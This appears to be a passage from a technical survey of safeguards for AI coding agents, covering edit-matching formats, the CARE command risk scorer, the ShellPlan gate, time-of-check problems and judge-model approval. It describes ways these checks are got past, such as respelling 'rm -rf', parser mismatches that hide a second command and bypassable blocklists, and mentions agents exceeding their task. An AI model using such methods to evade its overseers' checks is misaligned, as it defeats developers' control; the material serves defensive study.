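Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, expressed them in several formats, and applied them after changes to the files, such as shifted lines or different indentation. When the files were unchanged, every format in this table worked every time.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures after the file changed |
|---|---|---|
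| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

A unified diff lists the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them. It includes line numbers, but GNU patch, which applied the diffs, also compares the surrounding lines with the file.

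The 99.1% figure is the corruption rate for line-number edits after a one-line shift. Such an edit will almost always be wrong once the lines have moved, so a rate this high is expected. It shows that the format offers no protection against shifts, but it doesn't measure how often line-number edits corrupt files in real use, which also depends on how often files shift and how often models miscount.

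Edits that identified their target by function name failed silently 12.7% of the time even when the file had not changed, because the tool replaced a different function with the same name. In Python, for instance, two classes can each have a method called `save`.

A more precise address, such as `Task.save`, would distinguish the two. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents tools that address named functions, classes and methods. With these tools, the three more capable models made 76–88% fewer failed edits per task than when they quoted the text to be changed. This counts only edits that produced an error, so it doesn't show whether silent failures also fell. Even with fewer failed edits, GPT-5's success rate on bug-fixing tasks rose only from 66.0% to 67.2%.

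Quoting the old code is safe only if the tool refuses to act when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi had the tool change the first match instead, silent failures rose from zero to 2.0% with exact matching and 2.3% with matching that ignored whitespace. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), the same first-match rule produced a wrong result in 11 of 97 edits, all because the quoted text was repeated. That test included ordinary prose and JavaScript, where repeated passages were common.

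The major vendors' tools mostly follow the safer policy. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* tells developers to return an error unless the quoted text matches exactly one place, although the tool also has an insert command that takes a line number. The edit tool in OpenCode, an open-source agent, has the same rule for replacements, according to instructions reproduced in *AT-AT* (2026), but lets the agent explicitly ask to change every match. With the tool described in OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the harness reports a patch it can't apply as "failed", and the model can then reread the file and try again.

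### Refusing when the match is unclear

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, combines quoted code with strict rules about when to guess:

1. If the quoted passage is too short to identify a place reliably, refuse the edit.
2. Look for an exact match, then for one that differs only in whitespace. If exactly one place matches, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, score how closely other passages resemble the quoted one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apply the edit at the best match only if it scores at least 0.90 and leads the runner-up by at least 0.20.
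4. In all other cases, refuse.

The tool applies the edit when the best match scores 0.95 and the runner-up scores 0.60. It refuses when the runner-up scores 0.85, because the file then contains two plausible targets.

Robust-Apply produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials (0.01%). In that case, GNU patch was set to tolerate some mismatch in the surrounding lines and applied a change in the wrong place. A stricter setting would have prevented it.

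However, Robust-Apply rejects many edits that could have worked. After a file had changed, it correctly applied 51% of edits to a single place, compared with 98% for approximate matching. The simpler rule of ignoring whitespace and requiring a unique match reached 57.1% with no silent failures, so Robust-Apply's extra steps don't seem to help much with single edits. Althoubi recommends exact or whitespace-ignoring matching as a safe default that needs no tuning.

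Approximate matching is much riskier when one edit changes several places. Its silent failure rate rose to 39.3% for such edits because each quoted passage was shorter and easier to confuse with another. Althoubi considers approximate matching acceptable for edits that change only one place, if tests or a reviewer will catch the mistakes.

Refusals also add time and expense because the agent has to generate the edit again. Some models have trouble quoting code exactly, especially when it contains unusual characters or spacing. Patches can be even harder, and *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, 2026) reports that 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed in Bölük's benchmark.

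Bölük and antirez both built tools that put a short tag on each line, computed from the line's text. When the agent reads a file, it might see `22:f1| return "world";`, where 22 is the line number and `f1` is the tag. To change the line, the agent must give both the number and the tag. If a different line has moved to position 22, the tag probably won't match, and the tool rejects the edit. *Infant Agent* (2024) used an earlier form of this check, in which an agent editing by line number had to quote the first and last lines it would replace.

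In Bölük's test of 16 models, tagged lines did at least as well as quoted text for most models, and patches did worst for nearly all. The tasks were small bugs planted in single files from React, a JavaScript library, so the ranking may not hold for larger edits. A two-character tag like `f1` is also a weak safeguard, because if it uses hexadecimal digits, only 256 tags are possible and about one wrong line in 256 would match by chance.

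### What these checks assume

Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes but isn't trying to evade the checks. The checks also don't test whether anyone wants the change, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder would pass, as would an edit that puts faulty logic in the right place.

Verification also assumes that the harness executes the same text that the verifier inspected. Yang and colleagues found that this assumption often fails on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the 7,491 commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The most common change merged two backslashes into one. Of the 663 commands altered in this way that ran without the researchers' fix, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error. A verifier that read the model's original text would have passed these commands because the original text was correct.

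Other commands were so long that the tool cut them off, and they failed with misleading error messages that attributed the failure to the agent's own text. Yang and colleagues traced 306 parse errors to changes made after the model had written valid text. The agent recovered from 162 of these by retrying but never recovered from the other 144, so an agent can't always repair a failure that produces an error message.

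Whether a command reaches the shell unchanged depends on how the harness passes it. On Linux, all 4,012 commands collected from nine developers arrived unchanged. On Windows, the researchers' fix delivers Bash commands in a file so that no program on the way can reinterpret them, and it rejects any command it can't deliver intact.

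## Scoring the risk of a shell command before it runs

A command can be valid, reach the shell unchanged and still delete the wrong folder or send a password to a stranger. Such harm is harder to check for than invalid syntax because few commands are harmful in every situation. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that gives each command a risk score. The program allows commands with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends some of those in between to a judge model.

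A simpler approach is an allowlist. Visual Studio Code's release notes, *December 2025 (version 1.108)*, describe default rules that approve, for example, the search tool `rg` unless it uses one of two options, and any npm script defined in the project's `package.json` file. A developer can read such a list and predict which commands it will approve, but it gives no help with a command that isn't on it.

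### Putting the command in a standard form

Shells accept many spellings of the same command, so `rm -r -f` got past the sample hook that looked for `rm -rf`. Attackers can exploit this. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in Claude Code that let a rewritten command pass the tool's test for read-only commands.

CARE therefore starts by rewriting each command in a standard form. It removes wrappers, such as a shell that only starts another command, then simplifies quotation marks and decodes some encoded text. It uses fixed rules and never runs any part of the command, and it keeps the original text so later steps can search both versions.

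Next, CARE parses the rewritten command into a tree. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk term, CARE blocks the command. Without this rule, an attacker could avoid the check by writing a command the parser couldn't read.

### Four scores and a weighted sum

CARE gives the command four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What CARE examines | Low example | High example |
|---|---|---|---|
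| Meaning | The kind of program, from a list of about 250 | `ls`, which lists files (0) | `shred`, which destroys a file's contents (1) |
| Path | Which files the command names, and whether it writes to them | A file in the project folder (0) | A disk device (1) |
| Pattern | Matches with 139 rules for risky commands | No match (0) | A certain match with a rule from a public catalogue of attacks (1) |
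| Structure | How the parts of the command connect | An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another (0.05) | A pipe into a program that runs its input as code (1) |

To compute the pattern score, CARE multiplies a rule's confidence by a weight that depends on the rule's source. The weight is 1 for rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, 0.85 for rules from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse, and 0.60 for rules the researchers wrote themselves.

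The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. It treats anything in between as uncertain. The score is not a probability of harm. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds by trying them on a separate set of 1,313 commands.

Reading a system file is usually harmless, but changing it can be serious. On Linux, `/etc/profile` holds commands that run when a user logs in. The command `cat /etc/profile`, which prints the file, has a meaning score of 0 and a path score of 0.10. Its total is 0.03, so CARE allows it. The command `echo x >> /etc/profile` adds a line to the file. Because it writes to `/etc`, it scores 0.70 for both meaning and path, so its total is at least 0.42 and CARE blocks it. Secret keys are an exception. A file of cloud credentials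 scores 0.85 whether a command reads it or writes to it, because reading a key is enough to steal it.

Each score can add at most 0.30 to the total after weighting, so no single score can reach the blocking threshold of 0.35. A program missing from the list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so CARE allows unfamiliar programs unless another score counts against them.

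### Which uncertain commands go to the judge

CARE blocks an uncertain command without calling the judge model if the command strongly matches a rule from a public catalogue, has a meaning score of at least 0.70 in a high-risk class, writes to a protected file, or accesses a secret file. For example, printing the cloud credentials file scores about 0.26 if no pattern matches. This is below the upper threshold, but CARE still blocks the command because the file is secret.

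The remaining uncertain commands go to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an openly available model. The prompt contains the command, its score and the rules it matched. The prompt also tells the model to reply with one word, SAFE or DANGEROUS, and to choose DANGEROUS when unsure.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses `rsync` to copy a finished build to another machine. Programs that transfer data over a network score 0.40 for meaning, and a rule about copying between machines gives the command a pattern score of 0.75. The total is 0.345, just below the upper threshold. No fixed rule applies, so the command goes to the judge, which approves it.

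### Results on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a collection of simulated attacks, and from a benchmark of risky code. The safe ones came mainly from NL2Bash, a public set of commands with English descriptions. Commands made from the same template never appeared in both the tuning set and the test set.

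| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Judge model alone | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

Without its judge, CARE blocks every uncertain command. With or without the judge, it caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands. About 30 of the 53 missed commands reached outside the project folder.

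Of the 117 uncertain cases, fixed rules blocked 94 and the judge received the other 23. The judge kept 20 of them blocked and released three safe `rsync` commands, which cut false alarms from six to three. This change is too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.25).

A few slow decisions raise the mean time to 2.32 ms. Half of the commands took 0.24 ms or less, while the slowest 1% took over 50 ms because they went to the judge. These times come from a server with four high-end graphics processors. A judge reached over the internet would probably take longer.

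CARE also interfered little with ordinary work. On 300 tasks that asked for a shell command, it blocked one command, and the agent solved 57.00% of the tasks, compared with 57.33% without any checks. When the judge model alone checked the commands, it blocked 44, and the agent solved 50.00% of the tasks.

### Are rules better than a judge?

The judge-only check used the same model as CARE but did worse on both kinds of error. Its prompt listed types of danger but didn't include the scores or matched rules that CARE's judge receives. The model is also small by 2026 standards, so a stronger judge might do better.

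*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their task, gave the opposite ranking. A judge model detected 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the acceptable ones. A set of fixed rules detected 86% of the bad cases but flagged 78% of the acceptable ones. Since 8.1% of the cases were bad, about 60% of the judge's alerts were justified, compared with 9% of the rules' alerts.

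The two results are compatible because the rules were very different. A rule that only matches an alarming word will flag a lot of normal work. CARE's rules also depend on the type of program and the file it would change, and the researchers had tuned them on similar commands. Good rules therefore seem able to outperform a small judge on familiar commands.

### What each score contributes

Liu and colleagues removed one score at a time from the version without a judge.

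| Score removed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Meaning | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| Path | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Pattern | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |

The meaning score matters most. The pattern rules help, but removing them eliminates five of the six false alarms. The differences from removing each score may overstate its importance, because removing a score lowers the total for many commands. If the thresholds stayed the same, some commands would drop below 0.15 for that reason alone.

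The lower threshold has an even larger effect. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.10 raises the detection rate to 96.82%, but also raises the false alarm rate to 23.10%. This is probably because an unlisted program adds 0.105 to the score, just above the new threshold, so CARE would treat every unfamiliar program as suspicious, including many harmless ones. A longer list of programs might therefore improve CARE more than adjusting the weights again.

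### Unfamiliar attacks

The researchers also tested on three collections not used in the main test. The first contained GTFOBins entries for programs that CARE's rules hadn't drawn on, the second contained disguised dangerous commands, and the third came from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks. They paired each with an equal number of safe commands.

They reported the results as F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision. When half of the commands are dangerous, the detection rate *d* follows from F1 and the false alarm rate *f*:

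*d* = F1 × (1 + *f*) / (2 − F1)

The detection rates below come from this formula.

| Collection | CARE: detection rate | CARE: false alarm rate | Judge alone: detection rate | Judge alone: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins | 59% | 13.0% | 88% | 23.2% |
| Disguised commands | 89% | 11.6% | 98% | 25.2% |
| Exploit-DB | 54% | 8.1% | 72% | 22.0% |

CARE's false alarm rate was 9 to 14 times as high as in the main test. Some of the safe commands were deliberately difficult, such as one that deletes temporary files in a way that looks like an attack. Ordinary work might produce fewer false alarms, but the 0.91% figure depends on the choice of safe commands.

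The judge alone caught more attacks in all three collections, but it also raised roughly twice as many false alarms or more. Its advantage was largest for GTFOBins, where attacks use ordinary programs in unusual ways. CARE's lists cover only recorded uses, whereas a model may recognise others from its training. On Exploit-DB, even the 22 text patterns did better than CARE, because many of those attacks contain the same few destructive phrases. The patterns detected about 70% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%.

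### Attacks written by a model

In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts that asked for harmful actions and collected 600 of the commands it wrote. They ran the commands inside Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of a machine, and measured "realised harm", the share of commands that the check allowed and that then ran successfully.

With no check, realised harm was 74.83% rather than 100%, because about a quarter of the commands failed on their own. CARE without its judge halved the figure to 37.33%. CARE with the judge scored 52.50%, slightly worse than the 51.33% for the judge model alone, because the judge allowed about 90 commands that the rules would have blocked, and these ran successfully.

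In the main test, the judge had released no dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was more lenient here because the same model had written the attacks, but they didn't test this with a judge from another model family. They recommend the version without a judge for anyone who cares most about preventing harm, though it interferes more with ordinary work. On the 300 shell tasks, it blocked seven commands instead of one, and the agent solved 55.67% of the tasks instead of 57.00%. Its false alarm rate was also slightly higher on all three unfamiliar collections.

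Realised harm is useful for comparing checks, but it doesn't estimate damage in practice. Every prompt in the experiment asked for something harmful, and any command that ran without an error counted as harm, whatever it did.

### If ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous

In the main test, CARE with its judge blocked 167 dangerous commands and three safe ones, a precision of 98%. Precision was this high partly because 40% of the test commands were dangerous. The share is probably lower in real use, where agents spend most of their time reading files, running tests and searching code.

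Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many commands are dangerous. If 10 in every 10,000 were, then at the rates from the main test, CARE would catch about 8 of them (75.91%) and miss about 2. It would also block about 91 of the 9,990 safe commands (0.91%), so only about 8% of its roughly 99 blocks would be justified.

| Assumed dangerous commands per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Justified blocks |
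|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 91 | 0.8% |

The top row is the researchers' own illustration. The closest evidence from real use is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. These calls were not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which may be what the user wanted.

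Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins. He assumed a small office whose computers recorded a million events a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed that if most alarms were false, the person in charge would soon learn to ignore them all.

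If 10 in 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a twelfth of the measured rate, for half of its blocks to be justified. A test with 329 safe commands is far too small to measure such a low rate. The measured rate of 0.91% comes from three false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or roughly 30 to 260 false alarms among the 10,000 commands. At a rate of 10%, roughly the rate on the unfamiliar collections, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and fewer than 1% of the blocks would be justified.

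How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the block. If the harness refuses the command, the agent can try another approach. In a repeat of the 300 shell tasks with up to five turns each, CARE refused four commands in total, and the agent solved 65.33% of the tasks, the same share as with no check. One wrong refusal per 110 commands may therefore be acceptable.

Asking developers to review every blocked command would waste more of their time, because about 11 of every 12 requests would concern a safe command. An experimental VS Code feature adds a model-generated risk level and short explanation to the prompts that ask developers to approve terminal commands (GitHub, 2026). The explanation could help developers dismiss false alarms faster, but GitHub's announcement gives no error rates for the feature.

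### One command, without the request or the history

CARE receives the text of one command and some information about the file system, such as the location of the project folder. It has no access to the user's request or the earlier conversation, so it can't check whether anyone asked for the action.

The command `rm -r old_reports` deletes a folder inside the project. That is correct if the developer asked the agent to clear out old reports, but a serious mistake if the developer asked only for an analysis. The command gets the same score in both cases. The path score doesn't help, because CARE gives files in the project folder a 0 for both reading and writing. Unwanted deletion was the most common security complaint that Akhond and colleagues found, and agents do most of their work in the developer's own project.

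The test results provide little evidence about this kind of mistake because the dangerous commands mostly imitate attackers who steal keys or install hidden programs, not agents that misunderstand or ignore a developer. A judge that also reads the conversation could at least compare the command with the request. The judge prompt in *AgentTrust* (2026) has a place for this context and requires separate ratings for "scope creep" and reversibility, while CARE has no separate score for either.

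Commands that each look acceptable can also cause harm in combination. For example, one command might download a file and a later one run it. Liu and colleagues exclude such sequences from CARE's scope, although each command must still pass the check on its own. CARE also doesn't examine the contents of scripts, so `python migrate.py` gets the same score whether the script updates a database or empties it.

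CARE's decision applies only to the text and files it examined. If either changes before the shell runs the command, the approval is no longer good evidence that the command is safe, so the harness also has to ensure that each approval covers exactly what it executes.

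## Executing exactly the command that was approved

A gate in front of a shell usually parses a command, decides whether to allow it, and passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the two parsers disagree, the shell runs a different command from the one the gate approved. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) proposes ShellPlan, a gate that avoids the second parse by translating the command into a structured plan, checking the plan, and carrying it out without a shell.

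The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Li is withholding the code during the 90 days that vendors have to fix the reported problems, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

### One command, several interpretations

The command `cat "my notes.txt"` prints one file, `my notes.txt`. A checker that split the text at every space would find two file names, `"my` and `notes.txt"`, neither of which exists. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one can cause the checker to miss a second command hidden inside the first and approve it without checking it.

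The shell also rewrites a command before running it. It replaces `$REPORT` with the value of a variable and `*.log` with the names of matching files, so the command's effect depends on facts that aren't in its text. These expansion rules are hard to state exactly. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) calls them "obscure" and presents a new implementation of the standard shell, partly to define them precisely.

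The program then interprets its own arguments. `sort` normally prints sorted lines without changing any files, but one option makes it write the result to a file. A gate that classifies `sort` as read-only by name is wrong when that option is used, even if it parses the command text perfectly.

Li compared what eight production coding agents approved with what Bash then did. Every agent approved some commands whose effects broke the policy it was meant to enforce. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) points out that SQL injection exploits a similar mismatch between an application and its database.

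Mismatches also cause trouble without an attacker. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took commands that eight model configurations had written for 56 tasks and passed them through one additional shell parser, much as happens when a command is sent to a remote machine. Success rates fell by 55 to 73 percentage points. Depending on the setup, 23% to 47% of the failed runs reported success.

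In principle, a vendor could keep both parsers and prove that they agree. *Certified Splitting* (2026) shows that, for simple languages whose basic units follow regular patterns, software can decide whether two parsers agree and, if they don't, produce an input on which they differ. Bash is a poor candidate because how it divides a line into words can depend on a variable's current value.

### Compiling the command into a plan

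ShellPlan accepts only part of Bash. For a command such as `sort names.txt | uniq`, which prints each distinct line once, it works like this:

1. It compiles the text into a tree. Here the tree contains two commands, `sort` with the argument `names.txt` and `uniq` with no arguments, joined by a pipe. If the text uses a feature outside the supported part of Bash, ShellPlan escalates the whole command.
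2. It checks every command in the tree against the developer's policy and against a list of permitted forms for that program. This includes commands nested inside other commands.
3. It fills in variables and wildcards, then checks the arguments again, because only now are their final values known.
4. It starts each program through `execve`, a call to the operating system that takes a program's location and a ready-made list of arguments. Nothing parses the text a second time, so a semicolon inside an argument is just a character.

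The name of the program must appear literally in the command, so a variable can't supply it. The program must also be installed outside the project folder, because a malicious repository could contain its own file called `sort`.

ShellPlan's approval does not change the operating system's sandbox limits, so they would still apply to a harmful command that got past the gate. In some other designs, a command that passes the gate also runs with fewer restrictions, so a single wrong approval removes both protections.

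An agent could also avoid shell text altogether. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that can receive an action as a typed operation with full file paths. In a test with 65 sample commands, 25 had effects outside their permitted area without the gate. With the gate, none did, and it blocked no harmless commands. But the gate also accepts ordinary command strings, and it once interpreted the same field differently on the two input routes. The same request got opposite decisions depending on how it arrived, so structured input doesn't by itself prevent two interpretations. ShellPlan's practical advantage is that it works with the shell commands agents already write.

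### Listing what is allowed

A gate can list forbidden commands or permitted ones. A list of forbidden commands has to cover every harmful variant, which is difficult. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A gap in a list of permitted commands usually does less harm, because it makes the gate refuse a harmless command.

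ShellPlan has such lists for 20 common programs. Each list records which options the program may receive, whether each option takes a value, and how many file names may follow. The list for `sort` leaves out the options that write to a file or start another program. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect its output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.

Git needs an extra check because a repository's settings can make a harmless-looking Git command start other programs. ShellPlan reads those settings first and runs the command only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones.

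Some products already use a simpler form of this idea. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a developer can give the Codex agent a permitted command prefix, such as `gh pr view`, which Codex compares with each command's list of arguments. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators, and treats anything more complex as a single unit. ShellPlan's lists are more detailed, but somebody has to write one for each program and update it as the program changes.

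### What Li proves

The first theorem relates approval to execution. If ShellPlan escalates a command, it runs no part of the command and opens none of the files the command would redirect output to. If it admits the command, every process it starts directly is either a step of the approved plan that has passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, harmless probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings. It never passes any of the command's original text to a shell.

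The second theorem proves limits on what a plan can do, but only if every program in the plan has a list of permitted forms. Such a plan can't start unexpected programs, and it can write only to approved redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` needs, and an index file that Git refreshes during some read-only commands.

Both results are about a mathematical model of ShellPlan, and the second result depends on two assumptions. One is that the system's programs, the user's configuration and the inherited environment are trustworthy, so an attacker controls only the project's files and the text that the agent reads. The other is that each listed program behaves as its entry describes. Li tested part of this latter assumption by trying 1,213 options on the installed programs, and found no remaining mismatches between the entries and the programs on whether an option takes a value. An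 earlier round had found nine.

Neither theorem protects secrets, because Li excludes unauthorised reading from the threat model. An approved `cat` could therefore print a private key without violating either guarantee. The risk-scoring program CARE, by contrast, treats both reading and writing a key file as dangerous.

### Attacks and ordinary tasks

Li collected 4,174 attack commands that had each broken a read-only policy when Bash ran them. ShellPlan admitted none of them. The commands are less varied than one might expect from a set this large, because 2,685 were automatically generated mutations and another 968 came from templates. Only 33 reproduced published vulnerabilities.

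A gate that refused every command would score just as well, so it also matters how often ShellPlan refuses harmless commands. On a separate set, it refused 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.5%) and allowed none of the 316 commands that were not read-only.

The count of zero also applies to a repaired version. Li audited two earlier versions line by line and found 14 security faults in them. The audit of the final version still found that a specially prepared folder could let a command write to some of Git's own files when the policy allowed writing.

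In a second experiment, ten models each attempted 19 tasks, nine of which contained an attack. No person was available to approve escalated commands. The judge in the comparison was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the harness called over the network.

| | No gate | Judge model | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | 62 | 6 | 0 |
| Standard development tasks completed, of 60 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
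| Tasks that asked for unsupported shell features, of 40 | 40 | 37 | 25 |
| All ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Median checking time per task | 0 ms | 6,062 ms | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan's checks took about a millisecond per task, while the judge's took about six seconds. Because there were only 90 attack runs, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against ShellPlan extends up to 4.1%.

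### What the refusals cost

ShellPlan completed 13 fewer ordinary tasks than the judge model, but Li had written 12 of those 13 to request shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The two performed almost equally well on standard development work. How much a developer would lose therefore depends on how often an agent needs those features, and on whether it can complete the task another way when the gate rejects a command.

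The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard tasks with ShellPlan and 56 of 60 ordinary tasks overall. The four smaller models completed 33 of 40 without a gate but only 18 with it. Across all ten models, ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 ordinary runs, and the agent still finished the task in 36 of them, usually by rewriting the command. In everyday use, a person could approve some of the refused commands, which would let the agent finish more tasks but interrupt the developer.

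Other restrictions on agents have similar drawbacks. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that limited network access, file changes and user privileges. Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Most of the additional failures occurred because agents ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, rather than because they stopped early. The agents saw only an ordinary system error when they hit a restriction, whereas ShellPlan gives a reason for each refusal, which may help a capable model recover.

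### Commands from real agent sessions

Tasks written for an experiment may not resemble an agent's usual work, so Li also replayed 60 recorded sessions from 24 software projects, after fixing the predictions and method. In 48 of the sessions, agents had worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 read-only steps in those 48 sessions (75.2%).

In the other 12 sessions, which came from the OpenHands agent, ShellPlan admitted none of the 108 read-only steps. The agent had begun every command with `cd`, which changes the current folder, and ShellPlan doesn't support it. Across all 60 sessions, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for about 90% of the refused read-only steps. Supporting `nl` would take one more list entry, but supporting `cd` would require the compiler to track the current folder. Until it does, ShellPlan is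 unusable with an agent that begins every command with `cd`.

The steps that ShellPlan admitted changed nothing except for five refreshes of Git's index, which the assumptions allow. ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 direct comparisons.

One failure occurred in a separate test with 1,523 commands from the NL2Bash collection. ShellPlan admitted 434 of them, and for one it printed `test=` where Bash prints `test=hello world`. The fault did no damage, but a program that replaces the shell has to reproduce the shell's behaviour, because the model writes its commands for Bash. Where ShellPlan behaves differently, the developer gets exactly what the gate approved, but not the result the agent's command would have produced in Bash.

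### Why test runners fall outside the guarantee

A list of permitted forms can describe what `sort` does with its arguments, because `sort` behaves the same way in every project. The behavior of `pytest` depends on the project, because it runs the project's own code. Build tools such as `make` also follow instructions in a project file, and npm runs scripts that the project defines. Li assumes that an attacker may control all of these files.

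A developer can still permit such programs. The first theorem still holds, so ShellPlan starts only the `pytest` command it approved, but the second theorem no longer limits what that command does. When Li replayed the SWE-bench sessions with `pytest` permitted, 44 of the 398 admitted steps had effects that the policy prohibited, and `pytest` caused all 44.

This is a large exception for coding agents, which run tests constantly. Both commands in the `parse_deadline` example, `pytest` and `pip install python-dateutil`, fall outside the second theorem. A gate would have to analyse the project's code to predict their effects. A sandbox can restrict those effects without predicting them.

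### Changes between approval and execution

A gate can interpret a command correctly and still approve the wrong action if a file changes before the command runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose a gate allows a command to write to `build/report.txt`. Before the command opens the file, another process replaces the `build` folder with a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another location, in this case a folder outside the project. The command then writes its text there.

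ShellPlan guards against this by checking again as it opens the file. It goes through the path one folder at a time, refuses symbolic links, and confirms that each folder is the one it approved. It also inspects the file before erasing the old contents. Li tested this with 1,000 attempted writes while another process kept swapping a folder for a link. None of the writes landed outside the project, but 741 attempts ended in an unhandled error because the folder had disappeared during the check. Only 15 ended in a deliberate refusal when ShellPlan tried to open the file. The prototype would need to handle these errors before developers would want to use it.

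Files that a program reads are harder to protect, because the approved command often doesn't name them. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) gives the example of a deployment file whose only instruction is to run Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services. Terraform reads its settings from other files. If somebody edits one of those to grant extra permissions, the approved file doesn't change and still passes a check.

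Even without an attacker, other files that an approved task reads can change while the approved file stays the same. In the histories of 20 public projects, Hossen found 542 commits that altered a file the approved task would read, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. In all 20 projects, the approved file relied on other files, so the share doesn't apply to software in general.

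The remedy is to tie the approval to every file the task reads. A gate can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do, and combine these into one hash. If the combined hash has changed by the time the task is about to run, the approval is no longer valid. In Hossen's sample, a standing approval would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten. Tying the approval to the entire project would be simpler, but then every edit would cancel it.

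The difficult part is listing the files. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, they included every required file in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, they left out all the Terraform files for a Terraform deployment, and nothing in the records showed that files were missing. Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the hashes itself and not rely on the agent for the list. The gate could, for example, take the list from the deployment tool's log of the files it loaded.

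An approval can also expire after one use. Jing's gate issues a permit tied to the exact arguments, the identity of the files and a hash of their contents, and it accepts each permit only once. A replayed or altered request fails even if the policy would otherwise allow it.

Safeguards added to the agent itself have achieved less so far. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks in which something could change between a check and the action that relied on it. They rewrote the prompts, monitored the relevant data for changes, and merged the check and the action into a single tool. Together, these measures only reduced the share of runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

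An approval can depend on facts that aren't in any file on the developer's machine. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the one-use idea to business records, using the example of an approved invoice payment. If someone blocks the vendor before the payment goes out, the approval is no longer valid, even though the command and its arguments haven't changed.

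## Using a second model to approve an agent's actions

A judge model cannot tell whether a command such as `rm -r old_reports` is a mistake without also reading the conversation. Claude Code uses such a judge in auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking the developer to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the judge's design and gives its error rates.

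### Approval fatigue

In its original default mode, Claude Code asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

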